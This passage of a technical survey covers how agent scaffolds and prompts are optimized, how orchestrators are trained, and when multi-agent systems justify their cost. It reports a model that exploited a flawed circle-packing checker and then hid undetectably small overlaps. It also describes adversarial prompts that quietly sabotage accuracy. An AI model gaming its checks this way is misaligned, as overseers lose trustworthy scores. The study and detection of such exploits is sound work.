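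A search can also stall because its examples no longer reveal new failures. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, built an optimizer called Forge that writes new training tasks when progress stops. In one run, an agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, and it missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later it made the same mistake on Venmo and accepted only two of ten payment requests. Forge labeled both failures "incomplete paginated search" and could then generate other tasks that test for this mistake, including similar ones where the correction should not apply. A second agent checks each new task before the optimizer uses it. Across eight benchmarks, Forge beat GEPA and two other optimizers by 4.9 to 8.8 points on average.

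An optimizer learns some conventions this way that are specific to the benchmark. Forge recorded a failure when a system answered "Michael J. Fox" to a question about the actor who played Marty McFly, because the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". A prompt that asks for full legal names would raise the score but annoy most users. Forge also generated a question that asks for the professional name, which should discourage the optimizer from requiring legal names in every answer.

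### Rewriting the scaffold's code

A prompt optimizer cannot add a missing retry or change which files an agent reads first, because those changes require editing the scaffold. Developers often justify that effort by claiming that the scaffold alone can change a model's score sixfold. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) opens with this figure and cites a benchmark of mobile app development for it.

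*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 50 tasks from the iOS app of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks (12%) in Cursor and one (2%) in OpenCode. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split of seven successes at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The gap was much smaller with another model, GLM 4.6, which completed 12% in Codex and 8% in OpenCode. The tests inspect the text of the proposed code change without running the app, so they may reject a working solution that looks unusual.

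Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. They ran GPT-5.4-mini through five existing scaffolds on GAIA questions, three times each, and the scores ranged from 17% to 51%. A run that exceeded the time limit scored zero, so part of this gap may be due to speed.

Meta-Harness uses a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, to search for better scaffolds. Every scaffold tried so far has a folder with its code, its scores and the full record of its runs. The agent chooses what to read from these folders and writes one or more new scaffolds. The program checks that they run, tests them on the search tasks, saves the results in new folders and repeats the cycle. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. When the final test tasks are separate from the search tasks, the agent never sees results from the final test.

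Lee and colleagues tried this in three areas.

| Area | Best scaffold found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 48.6% | 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-written scaffold |
| Olympiad mathematics with a library of solved problems | 38.8% | 37.5% for ordinary keyword search, 34.1% without the library |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the scaffold it started from |

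The classification result is the strongest. Most of the gain comes from one dataset, on predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, but the same scaffold also beat ACE by 2.9 points on nine datasets that were not used in the search. The scaffold's prompt lists every possible label, gives one relevant example for each, and then shows pairs of similar examples with different labels. The mathematics scaffold improved all five models tested, including four that were not used in the search, though keyword search alone accounts for most of the improvement. On Terminal-Bench, the lead is between one and two tasks out of 89, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the final test.

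According to the log of the Terminal-Bench search, the agent's first two scaffolds each combined a plausible bug fix with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself. Both scored about 6 points below the starting scaffold. From the records, the agent noticed that the two shared only the prompt change and concluded that the model had been deleting files it still needed. Four more attempts also failed. The seventh scaffold, the best of the search, left the existing code alone and added one command at the start that lists the installed languages, tools and files, so the model doesn't have to spend its first few turns finding out.

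Raw records of the runs seem to have been essential in the classification search. When the agent saw only code and scores, its typical scaffold scored 34.6% on the search tasks. The score was 34.9% when the agent also saw summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it saw the raw records.

### Which models are good at it

Ursekar and colleagues built HarnessOpt-Bench to compare models as optimizers. Each model gets a small, plain scaffold for another model, and improves it as it sees fit. It can read detailed results on a set of development tasks, but on a separate set of validation tasks it gets only the total score. When it submits a final scaffold, a server tests this on tasks that the optimizer could not reach. The result is a normalized gain,

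g = (s⁺ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s₀ is the starting scaffold's score and s⁺ the final one's. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, the starting scaffold scored 34%. A gain of 0.67 means that the optimizer closed two thirds of the distance to 100%, which brings the score to 78%. The table shows the average of three runs for each model when it worked in a simple coding scaffold called mini-SWE-agent.

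| Optimizer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Across this and a second coding scaffold, Opus 5 ranked clearly first and Terra clearly last, while the data showed no clear order among the other three. Newer models should do better, since gains rose almost steadily across five Claude Opus releases and five GPT releases between November 2025 and July 2026.

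The starting scaffold matters at least as much as the optimizer. On GAIA, the average gain was 0.31 from a stub that did nothing, 0.16 from OpenCode, and 0.02 from a working research agent that already scored 60%. Gains declined in the same way on Terminal-Bench. On OfficeQA, the best optimizers started from a plain scaffold and beat every existing scaffold that Ursekar and colleagues tried. On GAIA, however, the best optimizer that started from the stub averaged 45%, below the 51% that OpenHands reached without tuning. Runs that started from OpenCode averaged about 56%, so starting from an existing scaffold can help. On three of the four benchmarks, the optimized scaffolds kept only part of their gain when run with a different model, so a developer who changes models should test the scaffold again.

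The optimizers requested full records in only 7 of the 180 runs. Optimizers that spent more of their time reading results produced smaller gains. This seems to contradict the finding from Meta-Harness, but it is a correlation, and an optimizer may read more because it is stuck. The optimizers also had a per-task summary of results, which may have been enough to locate most failures.

In one run on OfficeQA, Opus 5 improved the prompt and fixed how the scaffold handled malformed tool calls. It also had the scaffold attempt each question several times and merge the answers, ending with six attempts per question. The repeated attempts increase accuracy but use more compute, which the benchmark's score does not penalize.

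### Training the orchestrator

The third option is to train the model that decides which models to call. AOrchestra's small orchestrator, for instance, improved after training on recorded runs. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to rely on prompting alone. When prompted to choose among several models, GPT-5 sent most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family. The much weaker Qwen3-8B sent most of its work to GPT-5, the strongest option, regardless of cost.

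The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters to choose tools better. An attempt that fails the task gets no reward. For a successful one, the training software measures its cost, its duration and its use of each tool, rescales each measure from 0 to 1 within the batch, and adds them up, weighted by the user's preferences. If two successful attempts cost 10 and 50 cents, the lowest and highest costs in the batch, and the user's weight on cost is 0.5, the cheaper attempt's reward is 0.5 higher, all else being equal. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task so that the model wouldn't learn to always choose the same tool.

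On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the trained orchestrator scored 37.1% and GPT-5 scored 35.1%. On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the orchestrator beat GPT-5 by a wider margin at about 30% of the cost, and called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. The accuracy still comes largely from the bigger models, and the small orchestrator helps by choosing when their cost is justified.

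The Japanese company Sakana AI trained an orchestrator that also writes the prompts. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that plans up to five steps in advance. Its plan has three lists, which give the model for each step, that model's instructions, and the earlier answers it may see. For one programming problem, the orchestrator assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to read that answer and implement the algorithm in Python. It was trained on only 960 problems. A plan scored 0 if the scaffold could not read it, 0.5 if the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was right.

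The Conductor averaged 77.3 on seven benchmarks, against 74.8 for GPT-5, the best of the models it could call. But Gemini 2.5 Pro beats GPT-5 on two of the seven, so using the best single model for each benchmark would average 75.8. That leaves about 1.5 points for everything else the Conductor does, such as dividing up problems and having one model check another.

*TRINITY* (2025), also from Sakana AI, uses a coordinator that picks a model at each turn and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans or criticizes, a worker carries out part of the task, and a verifier checks the solution so far. The process stops when a verifier accepts the solution, so a lenient verifier can end it too early.

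Much larger teams are in commercial use. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as an orchestrator plus subagents that it creates during the task and can run in parallel, each with its own role, model and tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the main public example of a company training such an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and K2.6 can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These are Moonshot's own limits and don't show how many subagents a typical task needs.

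Training a model to work in parallel can teach it to make unnecessary calls. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) rewards its orchestrator, ParaManager, when its average number of calls per round reaches a threshold, and again when it uses enough different tools. A separate term for length and cost discourages padding. Moonshot instead uses a measure called Critical Steps, which penalizes parallel calls that don't bring the answer closer. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator, and compares alternative decisions from the same point in a task. It rewards plans that are complete enough to run and penalizes their cost. ParaManager's training data also includes runs in which a call failed or timed out and the orchestrator recovered by fixing the request or switching tools.

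### Training on short tasks for long ones

Training on long tasks takes a lot of compute because each attempt requires so many calls. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) argues that a suitable scaffold makes much of this training unnecessary. According to the paper, a model can handle an unfamiliar task if each of its calls gets a familiar, solvable input, a property it calls "locally in-distribution". In the contract audit, the prompt for one contract looks the same whether there are 50 contracts or 5,000, but the record of an orchestrator that reads every answer grows with the number of contracts.

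They tested this with the recursive scaffold that keeps the user's text in a Python variable. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. For OOLONG, the training prompts had about 32,000 tokens and the test prompts 256,000. With the recursive scaffold, scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. The model without a scaffold often did better in training but improved less on the long versions. A scaffold without sub-calls also did well where ordinary code could solve the task, but on tasks like OOLONG it again needed sub-calls to do well.

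Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, suggest that a model that sees the whole record can learn a shortcut that fails when the tasks change, such as copying an earlier value that always happens to equal the final answer in the training tasks. A model that sees only the current subproblem cannot learn this shortcut, because the misleading value isn't in its prompt. Hiding the rest of the record brings little advantage on tasks like those in training.

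Training on short tasks helped less on tasks of a different kind. On eight harder benchmarks, it raised the stronger Qwen3.8-27B's score by only 2.4 points. It raised Qwen3-30B's score from 15.3 to 22.3, about what that model scored with no scaffold or training.

For these benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 study examples from each and work out a program that could solve them. Opus then invented easier tasks with different content that the same program would solve. In some of these, the sub-calls were fake and returned answers prepared in advance, so practice took little compute. Training Qwen3.8-27B to imitate about 9,500 successful runs produced RLM-27B. It averages 58.5 on the eight benchmarks, 12.4 points above the untrained model's 46.1 in the same scaffold. The paper's abstract reports this gain as 26.9%. RLM-27B also used about half as many tokens and made at least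 one sub-call in 97% of its runs, compared with 43% before training.

The gains were uneven. The score on LooGLE, a test of reading very long documents, rose from 51.4 to 82.0, while BrowseComp-Plus stayed at about 65. None of the test questions appeared in training, but Opus designed the practice tasks around these benchmarks. The result therefore shows that a developer who knows what kind of long task is coming can prepare a model for it cheaply, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody anticipated.

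Another experiment chained together four tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given separately. If its errors were independent, it would have solved all four about 90% of the time, but it did so only 55% of the time. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each one lowered the success rate to 47%, while training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

### How automatic search goes wrong

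An optimizer keeps whatever scores highest, and some of the highest scores are due to luck. Suppose ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50%, and the optimizer tests each on a different set of 66 tasks. The highest measured score will be almost 60% on average. Using the same 66 tasks for all ten reduces this effect but does not remove it. In HarnessOpt-Bench, 162 runs have both a best validation score and a score for the final scaffold on the hidden tasks. The hidden-task score was lower in 115 of them. Zhou and Cheng saw the same pattern with prompts, especially on GPQA and IFBench.

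The remedy is to hold back a set of tasks that the optimizer never sees and that the developer uses only once, at the end. A developer who looks at the result, adjusts the search and tests again is now optimizing on the hidden tasks too. With 150 labelled contracts, the developer might let the optimizer learn from 50 and choose among candidates on another 50, then use the last 50 for the final test. Fifty contracts can confirm a large improvement but not one of two or three points. Running the old and new versions several times on the same hidden tasks helps separate a real gain from ordinary variation between runs.

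Hidden tasks do not help if the scoring is wrong. If 85% of the contracts have an audit clause, a prompt that always returns "present" scores 85%, and it will do just as well on hidden contracts. Scoring contracts with the clause separately from those without it would show that the prompt gets every contract in the second group wrong.

In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a model a flawed checker. The model had to write programs that pack circles into a square, with larger circles scoring more, but the checker didn't test whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model soon reached a score of 35.46, although the best valid packings score about 2.64, and an outside checker with the correct rules gave its solution 0. After the first repair to its checker, the model found solutions with overlaps too small for the checker to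 detect but larger than the rules allowed. The researchers caught both exploits by regularly comparing the two checkers, and they let the model change its own checker only in ways that brought the two back into agreement. In the audit, a lawyer who rereads a sample of contracts could serve as the outside checker, but would catch only the exploits that appear in that sample.

The other risk is that a system runs on prompts and code that nobody has read. The scaffolds from Meta-Harness are 100 to 1,000 lines long. Lee and colleagues point out that cheating is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, since anyone who reads the program can see an answer written into it. They searched the Terminal-Bench scaffolds for text copied from the tasks and checked them by eye.

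Reading is a less reliable check for prompts. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder for the final answer instead of an answer. A reviewer would probably have found the remarks odd but harmless. A more dependable check is to delete one instruction at a time, rerun the validation tasks that correspond to the hidden tasks, and leave out any instruction whose deletion makes no difference.

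## Deciding whether several agents are worth their cost

A developer can test whether an instruction is useful by deleting it and rerunning the tasks, and can test whole agents the same way, by replacing an orchestrator and its subagents with one agent and seeing whether the results get worse. The comparison is fair only if both versions can use about the same number of tokens, because a group of agents usually uses far more tokens than one agent.

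### What a group can gain and lose

Several agents can search in parallel. When Anthropic's research system had to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, it found the answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while a single agent searching step by step did not find them. Each subagent also starts with a fresh context window, which keeps the orchestrator's record short. Agents can have separate permissions too. Claude Code lets developers limit which tools each subagent has. In the contract audit, the subagents that read contracts would not need a tool for sending email.

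The main drawback of using several agents is that information gets lost when they condense it into briefs and reports for each other, whereas a single agent has its whole history available. Writing and reading these documents also uses tokens and takes time. Parallel work can still be faster overall. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running three to five subagents in parallel, each calling several tools at once. A single agent can also call several tools at once, so some of that saving doesn't require subagents.

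Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when a group beats one agent on the same total budget. In their main model, agents answer yes-or-no questions and combine their answers by majority vote. An agent's edge over chance is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is always right. With compute x, one agent has an edge of about kx^β, where β measures how much extra compute helps it. Combining N weak agents multiplies their edge by about N^s. If the agents share a budget B, each gets B/N, so the group's edge is

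k(B/N)^β × N^s = kB^β × N^(s−β)

The group wins if s is greater than β, which means that doubling the number of agents helps more than doubling one agent's compute.

Lost information and shared mistakes both lower s. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, the figure falls to 74%. Copies of one model with similar prompts are likely to share mistakes. The theory identifies what to measure, but the researchers tested it only in simulations, so it doesn't establish which real tasks suit a group of agents.

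### What Anthropic's research system shows

The best-known evidence for using several agents is Anthropic's June 2025 report that its multi-agent system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so if the test was scored out of 100, the single agent scored at most 53.

The group probably also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a group typically uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat and a single agent uses 4 times as many, so a group uses 3.75 times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on a problem.

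The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the design. To do that, Anthropic would have had to give the single agent as many tokens as the group, perhaps by running it four times and choosing the best answer. The 80% figure is a correlation from a different test, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 90.2% gain came from tokens.

Anthropic justifies the design by arguing that one agent cannot make good use of so many tokens, because its context window fills up. This argument was stronger in 2025, when the lead agent's window held 200,000 tokens, than it is now that the largest windows hold about a million. Using a better model is another option. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

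Anthropic recommends using several agents for valuable tasks that divide into many parallel parts, exceed one context window or involve many complex tools. In 2025, it considered most coding a poor fit because fewer parts can run in parallel.

### Holding the budget fixed

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of a system's design from the effect of its token budget. They kept the prompts, tools and average number of reasoning tokens the same for every arrangement, and varied only the model and how the agents worked together. The five arrangements were a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program joined together, an orchestrator with subagents, agents that debated with each other, and a hybrid of the last two. Testing these with nine models on six benchmarks would have given 270 configurations, but one model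 was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260.

The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change for two of the arrangements. On Finance Agent, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with an orchestrator, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
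| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Debate did better on two of these benchmarks, with gains of 9.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.6% on Workbench. Across all the benchmarks and arrangements, groups of agents did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but the results varied enormously.

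The run records help explain the extremes. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one subagent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, and none had to wait for the others.

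Kim and colleagues also found that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression in which the main terms for the number of agents are

0.040A − 0.236AP

where A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents helps while 0.040 − 0.236P is positive, which means while P is below 0.17, or about 45% in ordinary units.

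The exact threshold is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If the −0.236 is held fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 is also less certain once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a "practical selection rule". The rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only 20 tasks.

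When a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time, there is room for improvement, but a group of agents won't necessarily do better. In the table, a single agent averaged below 45% on three benchmarks, and using an orchestrator clearly improved results on only one of them, Finance Agent.

The full regression explains a little over a third of the variation in success rates on configurations held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full version picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-back configurations, but these come from benchmarks that were also used in the fitting. It predicts success rates on a new benchmark poorly.

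The experiment matched reasoning tokens, which probably leaves out many of the tokens used for coordination. Orchestrated groups succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% and 46.6%) but had only a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Their losses are more convincing because they had these extra tokens, but the extra tokens may also explain some of their gain on Finance Agent.

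Larger groups cost more still. In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of turns grows roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so going from three agents to six nearly triples it. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but the total number of tokens, which is what a developer pays for, rose with every increase in group size, so eight was not the cheapest size.

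### When software designs the group

The groups in these experiments might simply have been badly designed. Several research systems now search for a good design automatically, and *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tested six of them. It compared each with asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, which is a very simple way to use extra computing. It did not hold costs equal, but reported them afterwards. The table gives GPT-5's scores, with the cost of the whole test in brackets.

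| Test | One attempt | Five attempts and a vote | Best automatic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.1 ($7) | 87.4 ($46) | 87.0 ($39) |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 29.9 ($34) | 33.9 ($116) | 38.2 ($1,288) |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software bugs) | 43.9 ($15) | 57.1 ($286) | 56.0 ($227) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 83.3 ($13) | 83.9 ($67) | 81.6 ($126) |

Voting did at least as well as the best design everywhere except in mathematics. There the best design cost 11 times as much as voting, but MAS-Orchestra, another design, scored 37.6 for $147. The paper's claim that automatic designs "consistently underperform" is a little too strong. On GPQA-Diamond, the DyLAN design with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat voting by four points and cost less, although this was a single run. The costs include the search for a design. Some systems search only once, so their cost per task would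 be lower over thousands of tasks.

Voting is not always good value either. On BrowseComp-Plus, it raised the score by less than a point but cost five times as much as one attempt.

Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the designs and found little real division of labour. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately more than 90% of the time. Giving them all the same general role worked at least as well as making them a physicist, a chemist and a biologist (54.4% against 53.4%). Another system, AFlow, produced 14 final designs, and half just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

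The same paper contains one of the strongest results in favour of several agents. The researchers invented a task in which a model reads tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and works out who could have reached a profit target first. They designed a group of agents for it by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. All the investors are handled in parallel. Ordinary code then compares the results to find the winner.

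This raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% with voting to 96.5%, and the total cost from $478 to $555. The best automatic design reached 63.0% for $910. The researchers built the task to suit a group, and some of the gain must come from leaving the final comparison to code. Even so, the result shows that dividing the work well can add a lot at nearly the same cost. The model also has to be good enough at each part. GPT-4o scored about 22% with voting and about 23% with the group.

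### Agents that talk to customers

None of these tests involves a user who replies during the task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) added one by using τ²-bench, in which a model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The paper compared a single agent that handled the whole conversation with a group of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an agent that gave advice on company policy. All three ran on the same model. The group's token limit was four times the number of tokens the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation.

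About 7,950 conversations yielded 13 combinations of model and business that passed the researchers' basic checks. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of these and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations used for the main estimate, the group did 28 points worse on average. In two combinations, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so the 45% rule predicted that a group would help, but the group did 13 and 22 points worse.

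Many of the group's failures were due to its token budget, which ran out and ended a third of its conversations. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for the two low-scoring combinations, the group matched the single agent in one, using 5.5 times as many tokens, but still scored 10 points lower in the other. The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, and cases where the system failed to make a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

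However, the group's orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools. It often asked for tools that didn't exist or gave the wrong arguments, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's change requests exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment with this change. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this particular group than against groups in general.

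The researchers also gave a single agent the tool definitions and the group's cycle of planning and reviewing. In one of the low-scoring combinations, this agent succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the group. This suggests that planning and reviewing did not cause the group's low score, so the cause must have been dividing the work or hiding the definitions from the planner.

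Conversations are also hard to divide because the customer reveals information one message at a time. Coding tasks seem hard to divide too. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

### Folding subagents back into one loop

Anthropic's *Building agents* (22 October 2026) advises many business customers to replace their subagents with a single agent that loads skills as needed. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, this frequently gave better results than either subagents or one huge prompt, and was often cheaper and faster. One company found that the dozen specialist subagents behind its customer service made replies slow and inconsistent in tone. The advice probably reduces what these customers spend on Anthropic's models, which makes it more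 credible than a recommendation to add agents.

Anthropic often sees plans with a model to classify the request, then a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for different kinds of customer and an orchestrator on top. It usually finds that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would handle most of the work. It also warns against giving each department its own subagent, because users' tasks may not divide the way the company's departments do.

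Anthropic would keep subagents in three situations:

- A single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks have to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

An agent with hundreds of tools may not need subagents to choose among them, since a tool that searches for other tools also helps. Anthropic still uses subagents to check work and separate permissions, and its research system still has them. Separate permissions can justify a subagent even if it doesn't improve the score, because a subagent without a payment tool cannot make a payment.

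### An expensive planner with cheap workers

If a task needs several agents, they don't all have to run on the most expensive model. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5 directing cheaper Sonnet 5 workers kept 96% of an all-Fable 5 team's score on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. This is good evidence for switching an existing team's workers to a cheaper model, but it doesn't compare either team with a single agent.

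A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. In a Databricks test that Arize describes, Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet therefore cost more per coding task ($2.09 against $1.94) and completed fewer tasks (81% against 87%). The open model GLM 5.2 did about as well as Opus for $1.28 per task. Arize sells software for this kind of measurement, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

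The evidence conflicts on which role needs the stronger model. Arize cites a study by the AI company Writer in which delegation worked well only with the two strongest of six models, and AOrchestra's score also fell sharply with a small orchestrator. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where strong subagents under a weak orchestrator beat weak subagents under a strong one for all three model families. Their orchestrated teams that mixed models also scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the strong model.

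The weak models in that experiment, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were much less capable than today's cheap workers, which may explain part of the conflict. The task also matters, because workers doing web research have to judge what they find, while each worker in the contract audit answers one narrow question. A developer can test how much the choice of model matters for a given task by swapping the model in one role at a time.

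A router can also save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Arize reports that in a comparison of ten routing methods, several did not reliably beat using the best single model for everything.

### Working out the break-even point

Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* advises developers to reserve fan-out for work that justifies the cost. A short calculation shows which work does. Let p₁ and c₁ be the success rate and cost per task of a single agent, p₂ and c₂ those of a group, and V the value of a success. The group is worth using if p₂V − c₂ is greater than p₁V − c₁, which means

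V > (c₂ − c₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

Suppose one agent succeeds 40% of the time and costs $1 per task, while a group succeeds 70% of the time and costs $3.75, based on the ratio of Anthropic's token figures. The group costs $2.75 more and adds 0.3 successes per task on average, so it is worth using only if a success is worth more than 2.75 / 0.3, or about $9.17.

| Value of a success | One agent's average profit | The group's average profit |
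|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $1.00 | −$0.25 |
| $9.17 | $2.67 | $2.67 |
| $20.00 | $7.00 | $10.25 |

Dividing each system's cost by its success rate can give the wrong answer. If a success is worth $6, the group looks worthwhile because it costs $5.36 per success, but it makes a profit of $0.45 per task, while a single agent makes $1.40.

If each failure costs F, perhaps because someone acts on a wrong answer, then V + F must exceed $9.17. In the audit, missing a contract could cost thousands of dollars, so even a small improvement in accuracy would pay for several agents. c₁ and c₂ should also include the cost of waiting. If a group saves half an hour worth $10 to the user, it pays for itself even if the success rate doesn't improve.

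If the proportions from BrowseComp applied here, a group with cheaper workers would succeed 67.2% of the time for about $1.73, and the break-even value would fall from $9.17 to about $2.67.

The comparison should also let a single agent spend the extra money. If a test can check whether an answer is right, as in much programming, the scaffold can run the agent again after a failure. With up to three independent attempts, the agent would succeed 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the time at an average cost of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36, or $1.96, which is both better and cheaper than the group. Real attempts are not independent, however, and an agent that always fails on the same 60% of tasks gains nothing from retrying. If no test can check the answer, the scaffold has to rely on voting or another model's judgement, which usually helps less.

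The success rates are estimates. If a developer measures 40% and 70% on separate samples of 50 tasks each, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 49 percentage points, so the break-even value could be from about $6 to $24. Testing both systems on the same tasks usually narrows this range.

### A short decision procedure

1. Run one agent on at least 50 typical tasks, and record its success rate, cost and time. Read the failures, and fix any that come from missing tools or unclear instructions.
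2. Check whether the work divides into parts that don't need each other's results. If it doesn't, keep one agent, unless some part needs separate permissions, a fresh context or an independent check.
3. Let the single agent spend what the group would cost, through longer runs, retries or voting.
4. If it still falls short, build the smallest group that fits the task, with cheaper models wherever they do well enough, and run it on the same tasks.
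5. Work out the break-even value against the best single-agent version. Use the group if a success is worth clearly more than that, and repeat the comparison when a new model comes out.

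## Telling the scaffold's contribution from the model's ability

When a single agent and a group of agents run on the same model, any difference between their scores comes from the scaffold or from chance. Most published scores do not allow this comparison. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found that 93 of the 111 models in the public results for SWE-bench Verified appear with only one scaffold. A high score for one of these models does not, on its own, show how much the scaffold contributed.

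### A two-by-two example

To separate the two, a tester has to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Suppose two models and two scaffolds give these success rates, in percent. (The numbers are fictional.)

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Scaffold's average | 55 | 63 | 59 |

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, splits each score into five terms:

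score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

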